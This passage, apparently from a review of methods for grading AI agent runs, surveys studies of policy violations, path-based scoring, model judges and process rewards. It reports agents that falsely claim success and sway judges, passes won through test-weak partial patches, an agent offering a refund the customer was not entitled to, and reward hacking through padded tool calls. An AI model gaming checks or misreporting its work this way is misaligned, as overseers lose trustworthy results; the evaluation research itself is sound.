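Studies that look only at actions also report lower rates. Im cites Rabinovich and colleagues, who found hidden policy violations in 8% to 17% of the calls that changed data in τ²-bench's airline tasks, even when the final database was correct. Yu (2026), in *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, used fixed rules instead of a model judge to check runs on AgentDojo, which tests whether agents follow malicious instructions planted in tool outputs. Most successful runs broke none of the rules. Of 71 that broke at least one, 26 contained a change that the user had requested but the rules prohibited, so fixed rules produce false alarms too.

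At the other extreme, four in five successful runs on the customer-service benchmark CXBench failed on process. These studies used different agents and tasks, but much of the spread is probably due to how they defined a violation. Im's two annotators, for example, settled on a lenient definition that counts a run as compliant if its final state is compliant, even if the agent made and corrected missteps along the way.

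### Checking the violations by hand

Cao and colleagues read all 131 corrupt successes that the judge flagged in the airline tasks and confirmed 124 of them. This is good evidence that the judge seldom raised false alarms. They don't report a similar review of the successes that the judge cleared, so the true rate of violations could be higher.

The manual verdicts are not entirely consistent either. In one task, a customer with a family emergency asks to add insurance to an existing booking. According to the analysis of GPT-5's run, the agent was right to refuse because insurance can't be added after booking. In the analysis of Mistral's run on the same task, almost the same statement is counted as an invented rule.

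That task also shows how a fault in the benchmark can produce an undeserved pass. The rules don't allow the ticket to be cancelled or changed, so the answer key expects an unchanged database. Mistral offered to cancel it anyway and to add a $100 certificate the customer wasn't entitled to. The simulated customer accepted but ended the conversation in the same message, before Mistral could do either, so the database stayed unchanged and Mistral passed.

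GPT-5 handled the same customer better. It refused the forbidden requests, although it also tried to transfer her after she had declined a transfer. It then offered her a new booking for $186, which the policy allows. She accepted, but the simulator again ended the conversation too soon, before GPT-5 could make the booking. The missing booking counted against GPT-5 on execution consistency, but if GPT-5 had made it, the database would have differed from the key and the run would have failed. Cao and colleagues attribute four of Mistral's 14 execution failures to the same simulator defect.

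### Merging successful runs into a tree

A bug report in a coding benchmark comes without a policy on how to fix the bug, so a grader needs another standard. *AGENTLENS* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, May 2026) compared each run with other successful runs of the same task. It used 2,614 runs of the OpenHands coding agent, driven by eight models, on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, where hidden tests decide whether a run passes. Of these tasks, 47 had at least five passing runs, enough to build a reference. Those 47 tasks had 1,815 runs, of which 1,136 passed.

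The software builds the reference in three steps:

1. It labels each step of a run as exploration, implementation, verification or orchestration (planning and bookkeeping). The label depends on what came before. Reading a file is usually exploration, but reading a file the agent has just edited is verification.
2. It decides which steps in different runs are equivalent. Two reads or edits match if they concern the same function or if their line ranges overlap by at least 30%. Two search commands match if they share enough words, even if the agents used different search programs.
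3. It merges five passing runs into a prefix tree. Runs that start with equivalent steps share a path until they differ, and then the path branches.

Two short runs might merge like this:

```
search for function → read file ─┬→ edit function → run tests
                                 └→ write script that shows the bug → edit function → run script
```

Each path through the tree is a known way to pass. The tree resembles a tutoring system's behaviour graph, but software builds it from agents' runs, without an author choosing which paths to include. A bad route that happened to pass can therefore become part of the standard. On 30 of the 47 tasks, the runs available for merging included at least one that the same method later rated as poor.

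### How a new run gets its score

The software scores each run against a tree that excludes that run. It finds the path that best fits the run and combines six components into a quality score from 0 to 100.

| Component | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| Coverage: share of the best-matching path's steps that the run also contains | 25 |
| Coherence: whether the run moves forward through the stages | 25 |
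| Stage completeness: share of the reference's stages that the run matches at least once | 18 |
| Similarity between the two sequences of stages | 12 |
| Structural alignment: an F1 score that takes some account of order | 10 |
| Passing the hidden tests | 10 |

Coherence is calculated from the transitions between consecutive steps:

coherence = forward / (forward + backward) × (1 − blind retries / all transitions).

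An agent that reads, edits and tests makes two forward moves and scores 1 for coherence. If the test reveals a mistake and the agent reads, edits and tests again, it makes four forward moves and one backward move and scores 0.8. An agent that reads, edits and stops without testing also scores 1, although it would probably lose points for stage completeness. Ordinary debugging can therefore give an agent a lower coherence score than not looking for the mistake.

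Four of the components, worth 65 points, measure how closely a run resembles the reference. A passing run with perfect coherence but no match on those four would score 35. Sahoo and colleagues call passing runs "ideal" at 70 or above, "solid" from 47 up to 70, and "lucky" below 47. So an orderly run can count as lucky because it took a route that none of the five merged runs had taken.

### The lucky passes

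Of the 1,136 passing runs, 229 (20.2%) were ideal, 785 (69.1%) solid and 122 (10.7%) lucky. The share varied widely between models.

| Model | Pass rate | Lucky share of passes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 87.9% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.8% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o | 34.9% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.9% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 45.9% | 15.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.3% | 18.7% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 64.6% | 19.4% |
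| GPT-4.1 | 59.9% | 23.2% |

Sahoo and colleagues took the cut-off of 47 from a pilot set of 278 runs, where 46.4 best separated passes from failures on a different score, which had other components and gave no points for passing. They rounded that value up and applied it to the quality score, so the cut-off does not mark a point at which runs become unreliable. The lucky share also depends on which runs are in the trees. When they rebuilt the trees from other random selections of passing runs, and left out runs by the model being scored, the share was 8.3%.

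They also tested how well the tree-based score separates passing runs from failing ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen pass scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The tree-based score reached 0.766. A simpler method, which compares a run with every available passing run and keeps the best match, reached 0.805. Merging the runs into a tree did not improve the separation, though the tree has other advantages, such as showing the step at which a run left the known paths.

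Neither figure shows that the runs labeled lucky really were lucky. A high AUROC means a score predicts whether the tests pass, but every lucky run passed them, so the AUROC doesn't measure how well the score separates lucky runs from other passing runs. Seven annotators (five people and two language models) agreed closely on the labels for single steps, but Sahoo and colleagues report no independent ratings of whole runs.

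### What was wrong with the 122 runs

The software sorts the lucky runs into five groups, and these differ more than the shared label suggests.

| Group | Runs | Average steps | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal and unverified | 19 | 3.2 | 34,000 |
| Brute force | 42 | 35.6 | 857,000 |
| Incomplete implementation | 41 | 12.1 | 162,000 |
| Excessive exploration | 5 | 50.4 | 1,377,000 |
| Divergent but valid | 15 | 15.5 | 233,000 |

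The researchers themselves consider the 15 divergent runs false alarms. In one, the agent wrote a script to reproduce the bug, fixed the code, confirmed the fix and ran a further test. The run scored 37 because the agent's approach was not in the tree. Excluding these 15 runs lowers the lucky share to 9.4%.

Opus 4.6 produced 17 of the 19 minimal runs, in which the agent makes its edit within a few steps and stops. Sahoo and colleagues interpret these runs as overconfidence. But Opus 4.6 could also be like the experienced doctors who scored poorly on checklists because they skipped questions they didn't need to ask. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would have to know how often Opus 4.6 is wrong when it skips the tests.

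The two groups with the highest token counts are mainly evidence of inefficiency. In one run, GPT-4.1 made a one-line fix, ran the tests successfully and then looked through directories it had already seen for 57 more steps. The run used 2.6 million tokens. But the agent had checked its fix, so there is little reason to call the success lucky.

The software assigns a run to the "incomplete implementation" group based on signals in the run, such as low overlap with the reference. The name implies that the patch was only a partial fix and that the tests were too weak to detect this, but nobody examined the patches for missing behaviour.

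In one odd published example, GPT-5.3-Codex reportedly passed a task after six steps, having written a script to reproduce the bug but never edited the source code. SWE-bench's fail-to-pass tests should fail on unedited code, so either an edit is missing from the log or the tests passed for some other reason. In both cases, the run is a poor example of a partial fix. According to the case study, a GPT-4.1 run on the same task also passed without an edit. A fault in this task would matter because it accounts for 16 of the 122 lucky runs.

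The signs of a bad process aren't always reliable either. Sahoo and colleagues list regression cycles, in which an agent keeps returning to an earlier stage, as a sign of a lucky pass. Yet their software found these cycles in 18.0% of lucky runs and 47.6% of ideal ones, partly because ideal runs tend to be longer. Blind retries were about equally common in both groups, but when they occurred, they wasted 11.4 steps in lucky runs and 2.7 in ideal ones. The software also flagged 94.3% of lucky runs for missing verification, although 65 of the 122 contained at least one verification step.

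Comparing repeated runs could show whether the "lucky" runs succeeded by luck in the ordinary sense. If they did, a model that produced one should fail more often on its other attempts at the same task than a model that produced an ideal run. The data average nearly five runs per model and task, so this comparison should be possible, but Sahoo and colleagues don't report it. Until someone does, "unusual or untidy" describes these runs better than "lucky".

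### Wasted steps in coding runs

In *What Resolve Rate Hides* (July 2026), Shu, Chong and colleagues are more cautious about what a messy run means. They ran five combinations of a model and a coding program on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, for 2,500 runs in total. On one task, Claude Code and OpenCode both passed, but Claude Code took 10 steps with no failed actions, while OpenCode took 49 and had to recover from repeated failures.

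The TraceProbe software sorts the actions in each run into nine types, such as search, file read and file write, and looks for exactly defined patterns. For instance, a search loop is at least ten searches or file reads in a row with no edit or test among them.

| Pattern | Passing runs | Failing runs |
|---|---|---|
| Search loop | 41.1% | 56.1% |
| Reading one file three times within ten actions, with no edit to it | 34.0% | 44.7% |
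| No test command near the end | 63.2% | 58.2% |
| Claim of success with no passing test after the last edit | 7.6% | 9.5% |

Search loops are the strongest warning sign, but two in five successful runs contain one. They also appear in 34.2% of runs on easy tasks and 67.6% on hard ones, so a search loop may mean only that the bug was hard to find. Shu and colleagues treat the patterns as reasons to inspect a run and don't claim that the patterns explain why it failed.

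Successful runs were slightly more likely than failed ones to lack a final test. This weakens the case for treating an unverified fix as a lucky one, though on the harder SWE-bench Pro, failed runs were more likely to lack one. The measurement may also be poor, because TraceProbe detected a passing test command in fewer than 3% of all runs, which seems too low for agents that routinely run tests.

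OpenCode with GPT-5.4 took the fewest steps, a median of 14 per task, but had the largest share of failed actions (17.6%) and the lowest success rate. Codex made the most tool calls and had the highest success rate. Measuring cost and failed actions directly is therefore a better way to identify waste than scoring the path, because two efficient agents can inspect different files. Shu and colleagues found that Codex and OpenCode, both running GPT-5.4, chose noticeably different files in 93% of comparisons. The figure was only 18.6% for Claude Code and OpenCode, both running Opus 4.6.

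### Shortcuts that would fail elsewhere

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that some agents solved CORE-Bench's research tasks without running the reproduction. Such an agent may follow every rule and waste no steps, so its log can look tidy, but its answer is weak evidence that it could reproduce a paper whose results it can't look up. Graders need to read the logs carefully, because an agent that finds an answer does not always use it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, found one result in a public copy of the benchmark's data and continued without using it.

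In coding, the usual concern is a patch that handles little beyond the cases in the tests. *Probe to Generate* (2026) describes an example from the web framework Django. The tests check the output of `escape()`, a function that makes text safe to display on a web page. The full fix also has to change `urlize()`, which processes web addresses and depends on that output. A patch that changes only `escape()` passes every test but leaves `urlize()` broken. The result is therefore incorrect, and a better outcome check would reject it.

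Estimates of how often this happens vary. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a manual review of 251 patches by an early agent, in which 12.75% were wrong but passed, and a study of three later systems, in which an average of 7.8% of passing patches were wrong. The figure of about 20% in *SWE-ABS* (2026) came from stronger tests. The researchers first added tests for code that a fix affects but the original tests never run. They then generated plausible wrong patches that passed the existing tests and wrote new tests to reject them.

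Some of those rejections may be wrong. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that, before the main evaluation, the SWE-ABS researchers found that their new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks required details specific to the developers' own patch, and they revised or removed those tests. Some such tests may remain. Even so, running stronger tests is a more direct way to detect a partial fix than examining the steps the agent took. Applying them to the 41 "incomplete" patches from AgentLens would show how many really are incomplete.

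## Model judges that read the whole run

A language model can also read the run and decide whether the agent did the job. Cao and colleagues used such a judge to look for violations in successful runs. A model judge needs no reference path, so it can accept Run B even if nobody foresaw that order of steps. However, its prompt shows only part of what it will accept, and the agent's own account of its work can sway its verdict.

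*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, writes the basic design as

*ŷ* = J(*x*, *C*),

where *x* is the work to grade, *C* is the context that the developer supplies and *ŷ* is the verdict. For the flight task, *x* would be the messages and tool calls, and *C* might contain the airline's policy, a rubric and a reference solution. The survey distinguishes this design from judges that gather further evidence themselves, for example by opening the booking to see whether the date has changed.

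### Inputs and rubrics

More screenshots do not always make a judge more accurate. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) varied what they showed a simple judge from each run on a phone. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, accuracy was 91.2% with 16 fairly sharp screenshots and 86.6% with 192 blurry ones, at about the same cost. Microsoft's Universal Verifier, which Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, rates every screenshot for its relevance to each criterion in the rubric, then examines only the most relevant ones for that criterion.

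Rosset and colleagues attribute about half of their judge's improvement during development to better rubrics. The judge writes its rubric from the task alone, before it reads the run, because a model that writes and applies criteria at the same time tends to fit them to what the agent did. Models also invent requirements that the user never stated. Another common fault is penalizing one mistake under several criteria, as when Run D lost two of the three flight milestones because of a wrong date.

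The Universal Verifier gives a process score and an outcome grade. The process score is the points earned divided by the points available, counting only the criteria that turned out to apply. The outcome grade is pass or fail. An agent that finds the right product but then reaches a login page it has no password for gets full marks for process and fails on outcome.

A prompt can also set a standard that few users would share. *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) told its judges to report any inefficient or unnecessary step. Under that instruction, a judge could mark Run B's harmless fare lookup as an error.

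### AgentRewardBench

In 2025, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues published *AgentRewardBench*, a collection of 1,302 runs by four models on five benchmarks of web tasks. Six experts labelled whether each run succeeded, whether it risked unwanted side effects and whether it repeated actions without making progress. When two people labelled the same run, they agreed on whether it had succeeded 89.3% of the time.

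A grader's precision is the share of the runs it passed that the experts also passed, and its recall is the share of the runs the experts passed that it also passed. GPT-4o had the highest precision of the 12 judges, at 69.8%, so the experts did not pass about three in ten of the runs it passed. Its recall was 83.1%. The benchmarks' own rule-based checks had a precision of 83.8% but a recall of only 55.9%. One check rejected a sentence that correctly named Acadia National Park because the check required the name alone.

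Neither the GPT-4o judge nor the rules ranked the agents reliably. On WebArena, the experts passed 42.3% of GPT-4o's runs and 33.3% of those by Qwen2.5-VL, an open model, but both methods ranked Qwen first.

Some judges accepted the agent's account of its own actions. In one run, the agent kept failing to apply a search filter and then reported success, and the judge repeated the claim. The expert labels are open to dispute too. Rosset and colleagues rechecked 30 runs that the experts had labelled successful and, using their own definition of success, rejected eight.

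### Newer measurements

In 2026, model judges often agree with people about as well as people agree with one another. In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had people label every step of runs on 305 long computer tasks. *iPrefBench* (2026) compares a judge with people on 100 phone runs. The table gives Cohen's κ, which measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 as perfect agreement.

| Study | What the judge decided | Judge and people | People with one another |
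|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Gu and colleagues, best judge | Success of 931 phone runs | 90.9% | 88.4% |
| Rosset and colleagues | Success of 106 web runs | 88%, κ = 0.58 | κ = 0.53 to 0.57 |
| Wang, Zhang and colleagues, best judge | Completion of 2,814 subgoals | 94.1% | 95.6% |
| *iPrefBench* | Single rubric criteria | 95.7%, κ = 0.89 | Not given |

The 88% in the second row is less impressive than it looks, because only about one in six of those web runs succeeded and a judge that rejected every run would have been right more than 80% of the time. The Universal Verifier is a strict judge: it accepted 8% of the failed runs and rejected 31% of the successful ones. Switching an older judge to a newer model, GPT-5.2, also made it stricter. On another set of 140 runs, the share of failed runs it accepted fell from 45% to 10%, but the share of successful runs it rejected rose from 24% to 44%.

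Rosset and colleagues also showed the annotators the judge's reasoning. The annotators then changed 16.6% of their verdicts on outcomes, nearly always from success to failure. They may have missed those failures the first time, or they may have deferred to a detailed argument, so their higher agreement with the judge afterwards is weak evidence that the judge was right.

Different models make different mistakes with the same instructions. Wang, Gu and colleagues examined runs that at least four of five judging methods graded wrongly. With GPT-5-mini, 30 of the 48 errors were false rejections, often because the judge relied on the last screenshot and missed something the agent had completed earlier. With Qwen2.5-VL, 71 of 78 were false acceptances, including runs where the agent ignored a condition such as "nearest". An agent's rank shifted by up to 13 places depending on the judging method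 and model.

*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) avoids model judges wherever ordinary software can do the grading, partly because a new version of the judge could change the agents' ranking without anyone noticing. Where the benchmark needs a judge, it uses narrow yes-or-no questions, such as whether an animation matches a reference closely enough to pass.

### Verdicts on single steps

A judge that grades each step can show where a run went wrong, but these verdicts are less dependable. Pisupati and colleagues asked experienced data scientists to check 1,131 errors that judges had flagged in customer-service and coding runs. They fully agreed with 49%. In another 26%, the judge had found a faulty step but explained the fault badly, and the remaining 25% were false alarms. The strongest judge was right about the step in around 88% of cases and about the reason in around 65%.

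When GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, reasoned briefly, 41% of its flags were false alarms, compared with 16% when it reasoned at length. The annotators checked only flagged steps, so the study doesn't measure how many errors the judges missed.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that the difficulty depends on the question. The table gives F1 scores for GPT-5.6 Sol, their best judge, and for a second person who labelled the same steps.

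| Question about a step | Judge | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal does it serve? | 97.0 | 98.4 |
| Does it complete the subgoal? | 94.3 | 97.6 |
| Does it make progress? | 74.7 | 94.1 |
| Is the subgoal possible at all? | 61.9 | 91.6 |

Some of these questions have no clear answer, such as whether an edit that adds a feature and introduces a bug counts as progress. But people agreed far more often than the judge did, so ambiguity explains only part of the gap. The judge's advantage is its low cost. It graded all the runs for about $250, or 80 cents each, while annotators spent 5 to 20 hours on every task.

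### When the agent wrongly reports success

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studies false success, in which an agent reports that it has completed a task but fails the benchmark's check. The main data are 9,876 runs of τ²-bench by eight model families. Software searched the closing messages of the 1,730 failed runs for phrases such as "successfully" or "I cannot". It labelled 616 runs (36%) as false successes, 753 as honest failures and the rest as ambiguous. Manual labels for 200 of these runs matched the software's labels in 91.5% of cases. False successes made up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures and 79% of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's.

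Five judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and o3-mini, then tried to distinguish false successes from real ones, each using five prompts. The best AUROC, from Sonnet with the closing message removed, was 0.64, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Sonnet scored 0.63 when given the full task specification, including requirements the agent had never seen.

Confident wording clearly influenced the judges. Among failed runs, they rated false successes as more complete than honest failures. Three judges scored runs with confident wording an average of 0.27 to 0.36 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than runs that admitted failure. But wording can't be the whole explanation, because removing the closing message helped only a little. Some judges may also have been right, since Im found that this benchmark's check rejects a fair number of correctly handled requests. Advani would count such a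 run as a false success if the agent reported that it was done.

A small classifier did better. It counts words and two-word phrases in the closing message and passes the counts to a set of decision trees. On tasks that were not in its training data, it reached an AUROC of 0.83 and took about a millisecond per run, compared with four seconds for a judge. But it depended on the vocabulary of its subject. When it trained on airline runs and graded retail runs, or the reverse, its AUROC fell to 0.67.

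Advani also reports that when each flags a tenth of the runs, the classifier finds 72% of false successes and the best judge finds only 13%. This comparison is unfair to the judge. The published precision figures imply that about 7% of the runs in the classifier's test were false successes, compared with nearly half in the judge's. Even a perfect grader that flagged a tenth of the runs in the judge's test would have found only about 21% of the false successes. The AUROC comparison is sounder because AUROC doesn't depend on how common false successes are.

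In a second test, on AppWorld, the classifier scored 0.95 and the best judge scored 0.54. The classifier had to separate agents that claimed success from agents that admitted failure, while the judges had to say whether the agent had completed its task. Every run had failed, so a perfect judge would have answered "no" every time and scored 0.5.

### When a reference helps the judge

Without a reference, a judge has to work out the right answer itself. In *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro agreed with human labels on 92% of 720 samples when it had reference answers and on 81% without them. A reference should help most when the grade depends on a fact the judge can't easily establish, such as which of several flights was cheapest.

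A judge that sees a reference may start to grade similarity to it. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) finds that references make judges of written answers more accurate, but its prompt tells the judge to choose the output with "closer similarity to the reference". A judge given the same instruction for an agent's run would be grading the path, though it would allow for different wording. If the reference for the basic economy ticket were a refusal, the judge would probably fail a run that took the upgrade route and not check whether the policy allows that route.

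*SkillForge* (2026), a study of technical-support agents, reduces this risk by having the judge extract the core action from an expert's reply and treat that reply as one acceptable solution among others. Its judge agreed with experts on over 90% of a sample. For the flight task, a developer could similarly give the judge the required date and the identity rule but not the list of calls.

A judge that accepts different valid ways of completing a task can look imprecise if researchers treat a benchmark's test scripts as the truth, because the scripts sometimes reject successful runs. In *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026), one annotator found 37 OSWorld runs that the scripts had wrongly rejected and another found 35, with 34 runs on both lists. In one case, the scripts rejected a run because the agent had used typed commands instead of the graphical interface.

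### GroundEval

*GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) replaces the judge with fixed rules about evidence. It is for agents that answer questions from company records, where an answer can be true but rest on a document that the person in question had no right to see. Software observes a run and drafts a "contract", which a person then corrects. The contract states which records the agent must check and which it may use, given a person's role and a date, but it doesn't prescribe a sequence of steps.

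There are three kinds of question. Silence questions test whether the agent searched the expected places before it said that something had not happened. Perspective questions ask whether a given person could have known a fact at a given time, and counterfactual questions ask whether one event would have happened without another. The score is

(*w*ₐ × answer score + *w*ₜ × evidence score) × (1 − *v*)²,

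where *v* is the rate at which tool calls broke a rule about access or dates. For silence questions, *w*ₐ is 0.3 and *w*ₜ is 0.7. An agent that breaks the rules in half its calls loses three quarters of its score.

In the main example, an agent said that a page had not been created on 2 March. The page existed, but the agent had never opened it. The agent scored 0 for its answer and 0.273 for its evidence, or 0.191 overall. Two model judges gave the same answer 0.90 and 0.85. But those judges saw only the question and the agent's written reply, without the tool calls, so the example is little evidence about judges that read the whole run. A simple comparison with the stored answer would also have failed this agent.

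The wider results raise doubts about the questions themselves. Flynt tested one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 96 questions, and it scored lower with tools than without them on two types. Its average answer score was 0.36 with tools and 0.49 without on silence questions, and 0.06 with tools and 0.22 without on counterfactual questions. The rules always give the same run the same score, but a faulty contract would produce the same wrong score every time.

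Rules of this kind work well for the identity check. They would flag Run C, in which the agent opened a booking before it was allowed to see it, and would accept the permitted lookups in any order. They would not detect that an agent was rude or explained the fare badly, but a model judge could.

### DynSTEER

*DynSTEER* combines fixed checks with model judges and grades a run in stages. Before the run, a model drafts about six plans from the task description and the available tools, without seeing a reference solution. Software discards invalid plans and keeps the milestones that appear in most of the remaining plans. Compared with the experts' graphs in ToolSandbox, the resulting milestone graphs had an F1 of 0.83 for tool operations.

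Each time the agent reaches a milestone, the software finds the most recent earlier milestone that every route to the current one must pass through, and grades the steps since then as one stage. It scores up to seven qualities, including progress, safety and recovery from errors. If a stage goes well, the software grades the next one using only rules. If a quality scores badly or the grade is uncertain, a model judge examines that quality more closely in the next stage. This took roughly one or two judge calls for every ten agent steps.

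The software can also stop a run after a dangerous action, persistently low scores or 16 observations without progress towards a new milestone. The researchers replayed recorded runs and estimate that stopping would have saved 17.7% of the steps on 509 ToolSandbox scenarios and 8.4% on 39 SWE-bench Pro tasks. They had sampled 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks but dropped 61 because of technical failures.

*DynSTEER* mainly claims that its method separates models better than grading the whole run at once. Its measure divides the spread of the models' average scores by their mean, then multiplies by the square root of the share of model pairs that differ by more than one point. On ToolSandbox, this rose from 0.027 to 0.050. A higher value means that the scores are further apart, but they may not be more accurate. Much of the gain comes from stopping runs early. In a smaller test, the value was 0.053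 with stopping and 0.029 without it, compared with 0.023 for whole-run grading. An agent that took a valid route outside the milestones would appear to make no progress, so the software could stop it before it reached the right result.

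## Training on path similarity and step scores

Developers also use path scores and verdicts on single steps as training rewards, so a flaw in either can change how the agent behaves.

### How a score changes behaviour

GRPO, which compares a group of attempts at the same task, gives an attempt with score *r* the advantage

*A* = (*r* − *μ*)/*σ*,

where *μ* is the group's average score and *σ* is the standard deviation. Training makes the text of attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the text of attempts with a negative advantage less likely.

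Suppose one of eight attempts at the flight task matches Run A and the other seven match Run D. The reward is 1 for the right booking and 0 otherwise, so Run A has an advantage of 2.65 and each Run D has −0.38. Every step gets the advantage of its whole run, so the seven failures make the identity check less likely, along with the wrong date. But the successful run also includes the identity check, and 2.65 − 7 × 0.38 is about zero, so the effects on the check roughly cancel. Training mainly changes the choice of date, which is the only thing that differs between the runs.

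With an outcome reward, which depends only on the result, this works only if at least one attempt succeeds. Suppose a task has four independent steps and the agent gets each right 30% of the time. It completes the task on 0.8% of attempts, so in 94% of groups of eight, every attempt fails and the agent learns nothing from GRPO. If the reward instead counts the correct steps, all eight attempts get the same score in fewer than 0.1% of groups. This is the main argument for a process reward, which gives credit for intermediate steps.

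### Process feedback in mathematics

Researchers tested process rewards early on in mathematics, because people can check a solution line by line. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) found that feedback on final answers was enough to keep wrong answers rare and needed fewer labels than feedback on steps. Process feedback, or something that approximated it, helped keep mistakes in the reasoning rare. The paper's general advice is to use outcome feedback where a reliable and complete check of the result exists, and process feedback elsewhere. By that rule, an airline that requires identity checks shouldn't train its agent on the final state of the database alone.

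*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., OpenAI, 2023) trained a model to predict human labels for individual steps in solutions to competition problems. When this model chose among many candidate solutions, it picked a correct one more often than a model trained only on final answers. The labelers judged each step on its merits, so a valid step did not have to match a reference path. However, the paper did not use the step scores to train the model that wrote the solutions, so that model could not learn to exploit them.

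### When a bonus makes repetition pay

Programs were exploiting step bonuses before language models existed. In a well-known case from 1998, a program learning to ride a bicycle received a bonus for progress towards a goal, and it learned to ride in circles and collect the bonus repeatedly.

The same thing can happen in the flight example. Suppose the right booking earns 1 point, every call that matches a reference call earns 0.1, and the agent may make at most 16 calls.

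| Run | Matching calls | Bonus | Booking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 4 | 0.4 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Opens the booking 16 times and never changes it | 16 | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Opens the booking 13 times and makes the other three reference calls once each | 16 | 1.6 | 1 | 2.6 |

An agent that never moves the flight outscores Run A, and one that wastes 12 calls before finishing scores highest. Cutting the bonus to 0.01 would make finishing worthwhile, but the run with the wasted calls would still beat Run A by 1.16 to 1.04.

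Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed which bonuses avoid this problem. Their theorem concerns a Markov decision process, a standard model in which the next state depends only on the current state and the action. Let Φ be any function that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state. The permitted bonus for moving from state *s* to state *s*′ is

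*F* = *γ*Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*),

where *γ*, the discount factor, is between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Adding this bonus leaves the best policy unchanged, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions.

The reason is that the bonuses cancel. In a run of *T* steps from *s*₀ to *s*_T, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The discounted total is

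*γ*^*T* Φ(*s*_T) − Φ(*s*₀).

If Φ is zero whenever a run ends, the total bonus is −Φ(*s*₀), which is the same for every run from the same starting point. The bonus therefore can't change which of those runs scores higher.

For the flight task, Φ could be 0.1 times the number of different reference calls the agent has made so far, falling to zero at the end. With *γ* = 1, Run A's bonuses are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and −0.3, which add up to zero. The other two runs' bonuses also add up to zero, so Run A and the padded run now score 1 and the unfinished run scores 0. With *γ* below 1, Run A would score higher than the padded run because it gets the booking right sooner. The distance measure from the beam-balancing task, *d*(*s*) − *d*(*s*′), is a bonus of this kind with *γ* = 1 and Φ = −*d*.

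Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other kind of added bonus may change the best policy. According to the course notes *Reward Shaping*, Porteus reached a similar result in 1975, and later work extended the theorem to potentials that change over time.

The theorem gives little assurance about the rewards developers usually give agents. Some methods, such as basic GRPO, reduce each run to one total, so a bonus that adds the same amount to every run has no effect. A path score can influence such a method only if it differs between runs, and then the theorem no longer applies. F1, for example, gives Run B a lower score than Run A although both succeed. The theorem also covers only the best possible policy, and training may stop well short of that.

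### ToolRL

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRL*, trained small models on similarity to reference tool calls. The reward has two parts. An answer gets 1 point for format if it contains the required sections in the right order. It then gets a correctness score based on

- the overlap between its tool names and the reference's, from 0 to 1
- the overlap in argument names for each reference call, from 0 to 1
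- 1 point for each argument value that matches.

The software pairs the calls to get the highest total. If *R* is that total and *S* is the maximum possible, the correctness score is 6*R*/*S* − 3, so the whole reward runs from −3 to 4.

Qian and colleagues cut longer runs into single steps for training. At each step, the model receives the conversation so far and has to produce the next call in the reference. The table shows the rewards that steps from the flight example would get under this scheme, assuming `change_flight` takes a booking number and a date, `get_booking` takes only a booking number, and the format is right.

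| Reference call | Model's call | *R*/*S* | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| `change_flight` | The same call with the same arguments | 4/4 | 4 |
| `change_flight` | The same call with a wrong date, as in Run D | 3/4 | 2.5 |
| `get_booking` | `search_flights`, as in Run B | 0/3 | −2 |

The harmless change of order scores as low as a call to an irrelevant tool, while the call that puts the customer on the wrong flight gets most of the marks.

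Even so, training on the reward with 4,000 examples raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard from 42.0% to 58.4%. Training the model to imitate the same examples lowered it to 36.5%. The model trained on the reward also improved slightly, from 69.6% to 72.0%, on a question-answering test with web search that grades only the final answer. Learning to resemble a reference can therefore teach skills that carry over to tasks without one. Accuracy remained low on the leaderboard's long, multi-turn conversations, at 18.1% for the 7B model and below 4% for the three smaller models.

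Models that had first imitated some of the examples earned higher rewards during training but generally did worse on the benchmarks. Qian and colleagues also tried a bonus for longer written reasoning. The reasoning usually got longer, but the smallest model's accuracy on the leaderboard fell from 46.2% to 33.2%. When none of the available tools could help, that model refrained from calling one only 4.5% of the time, compared with 56.4% without the bonus.

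According to Liu and colleagues, some other developers keep a simple pass-or-fail reward, while others change how strictly they grade the arguments as training proceeds, or deduct points for excess calls.

### A reward without a reference path

*TIER* (Kulkarni, Lu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the reference path with checks that software can run on any sequence of calls. A sequence can earn up to ten points, which the software scales to a maximum of 1.

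| Part | Points | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 1 | The software can read the sequence |
| Schema | 3 | The tools exist, and the names and types of the arguments fit each tool's published description |
| Execution | 1 | Every call runs without an error |
| Answer | 5 | The final output is correct |

A wrong argument name or type lowers the score by a quarter of a point. The answer is worth half the total because models trained with a lower weight on the answer learned to write valid calls that ran but gave wrong answers.

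The main test, DepthBench, has 163 simulated tools and 1,710 questions that need up to six calls each. For example, a request for car listings from nearby dealerships takes three calls: one to find the user's location, one to find dealerships there, and one to get their listings. The model writes the whole sequence at once, with placeholders for replies it hasn't yet seen. No tool from training appears in the final test.

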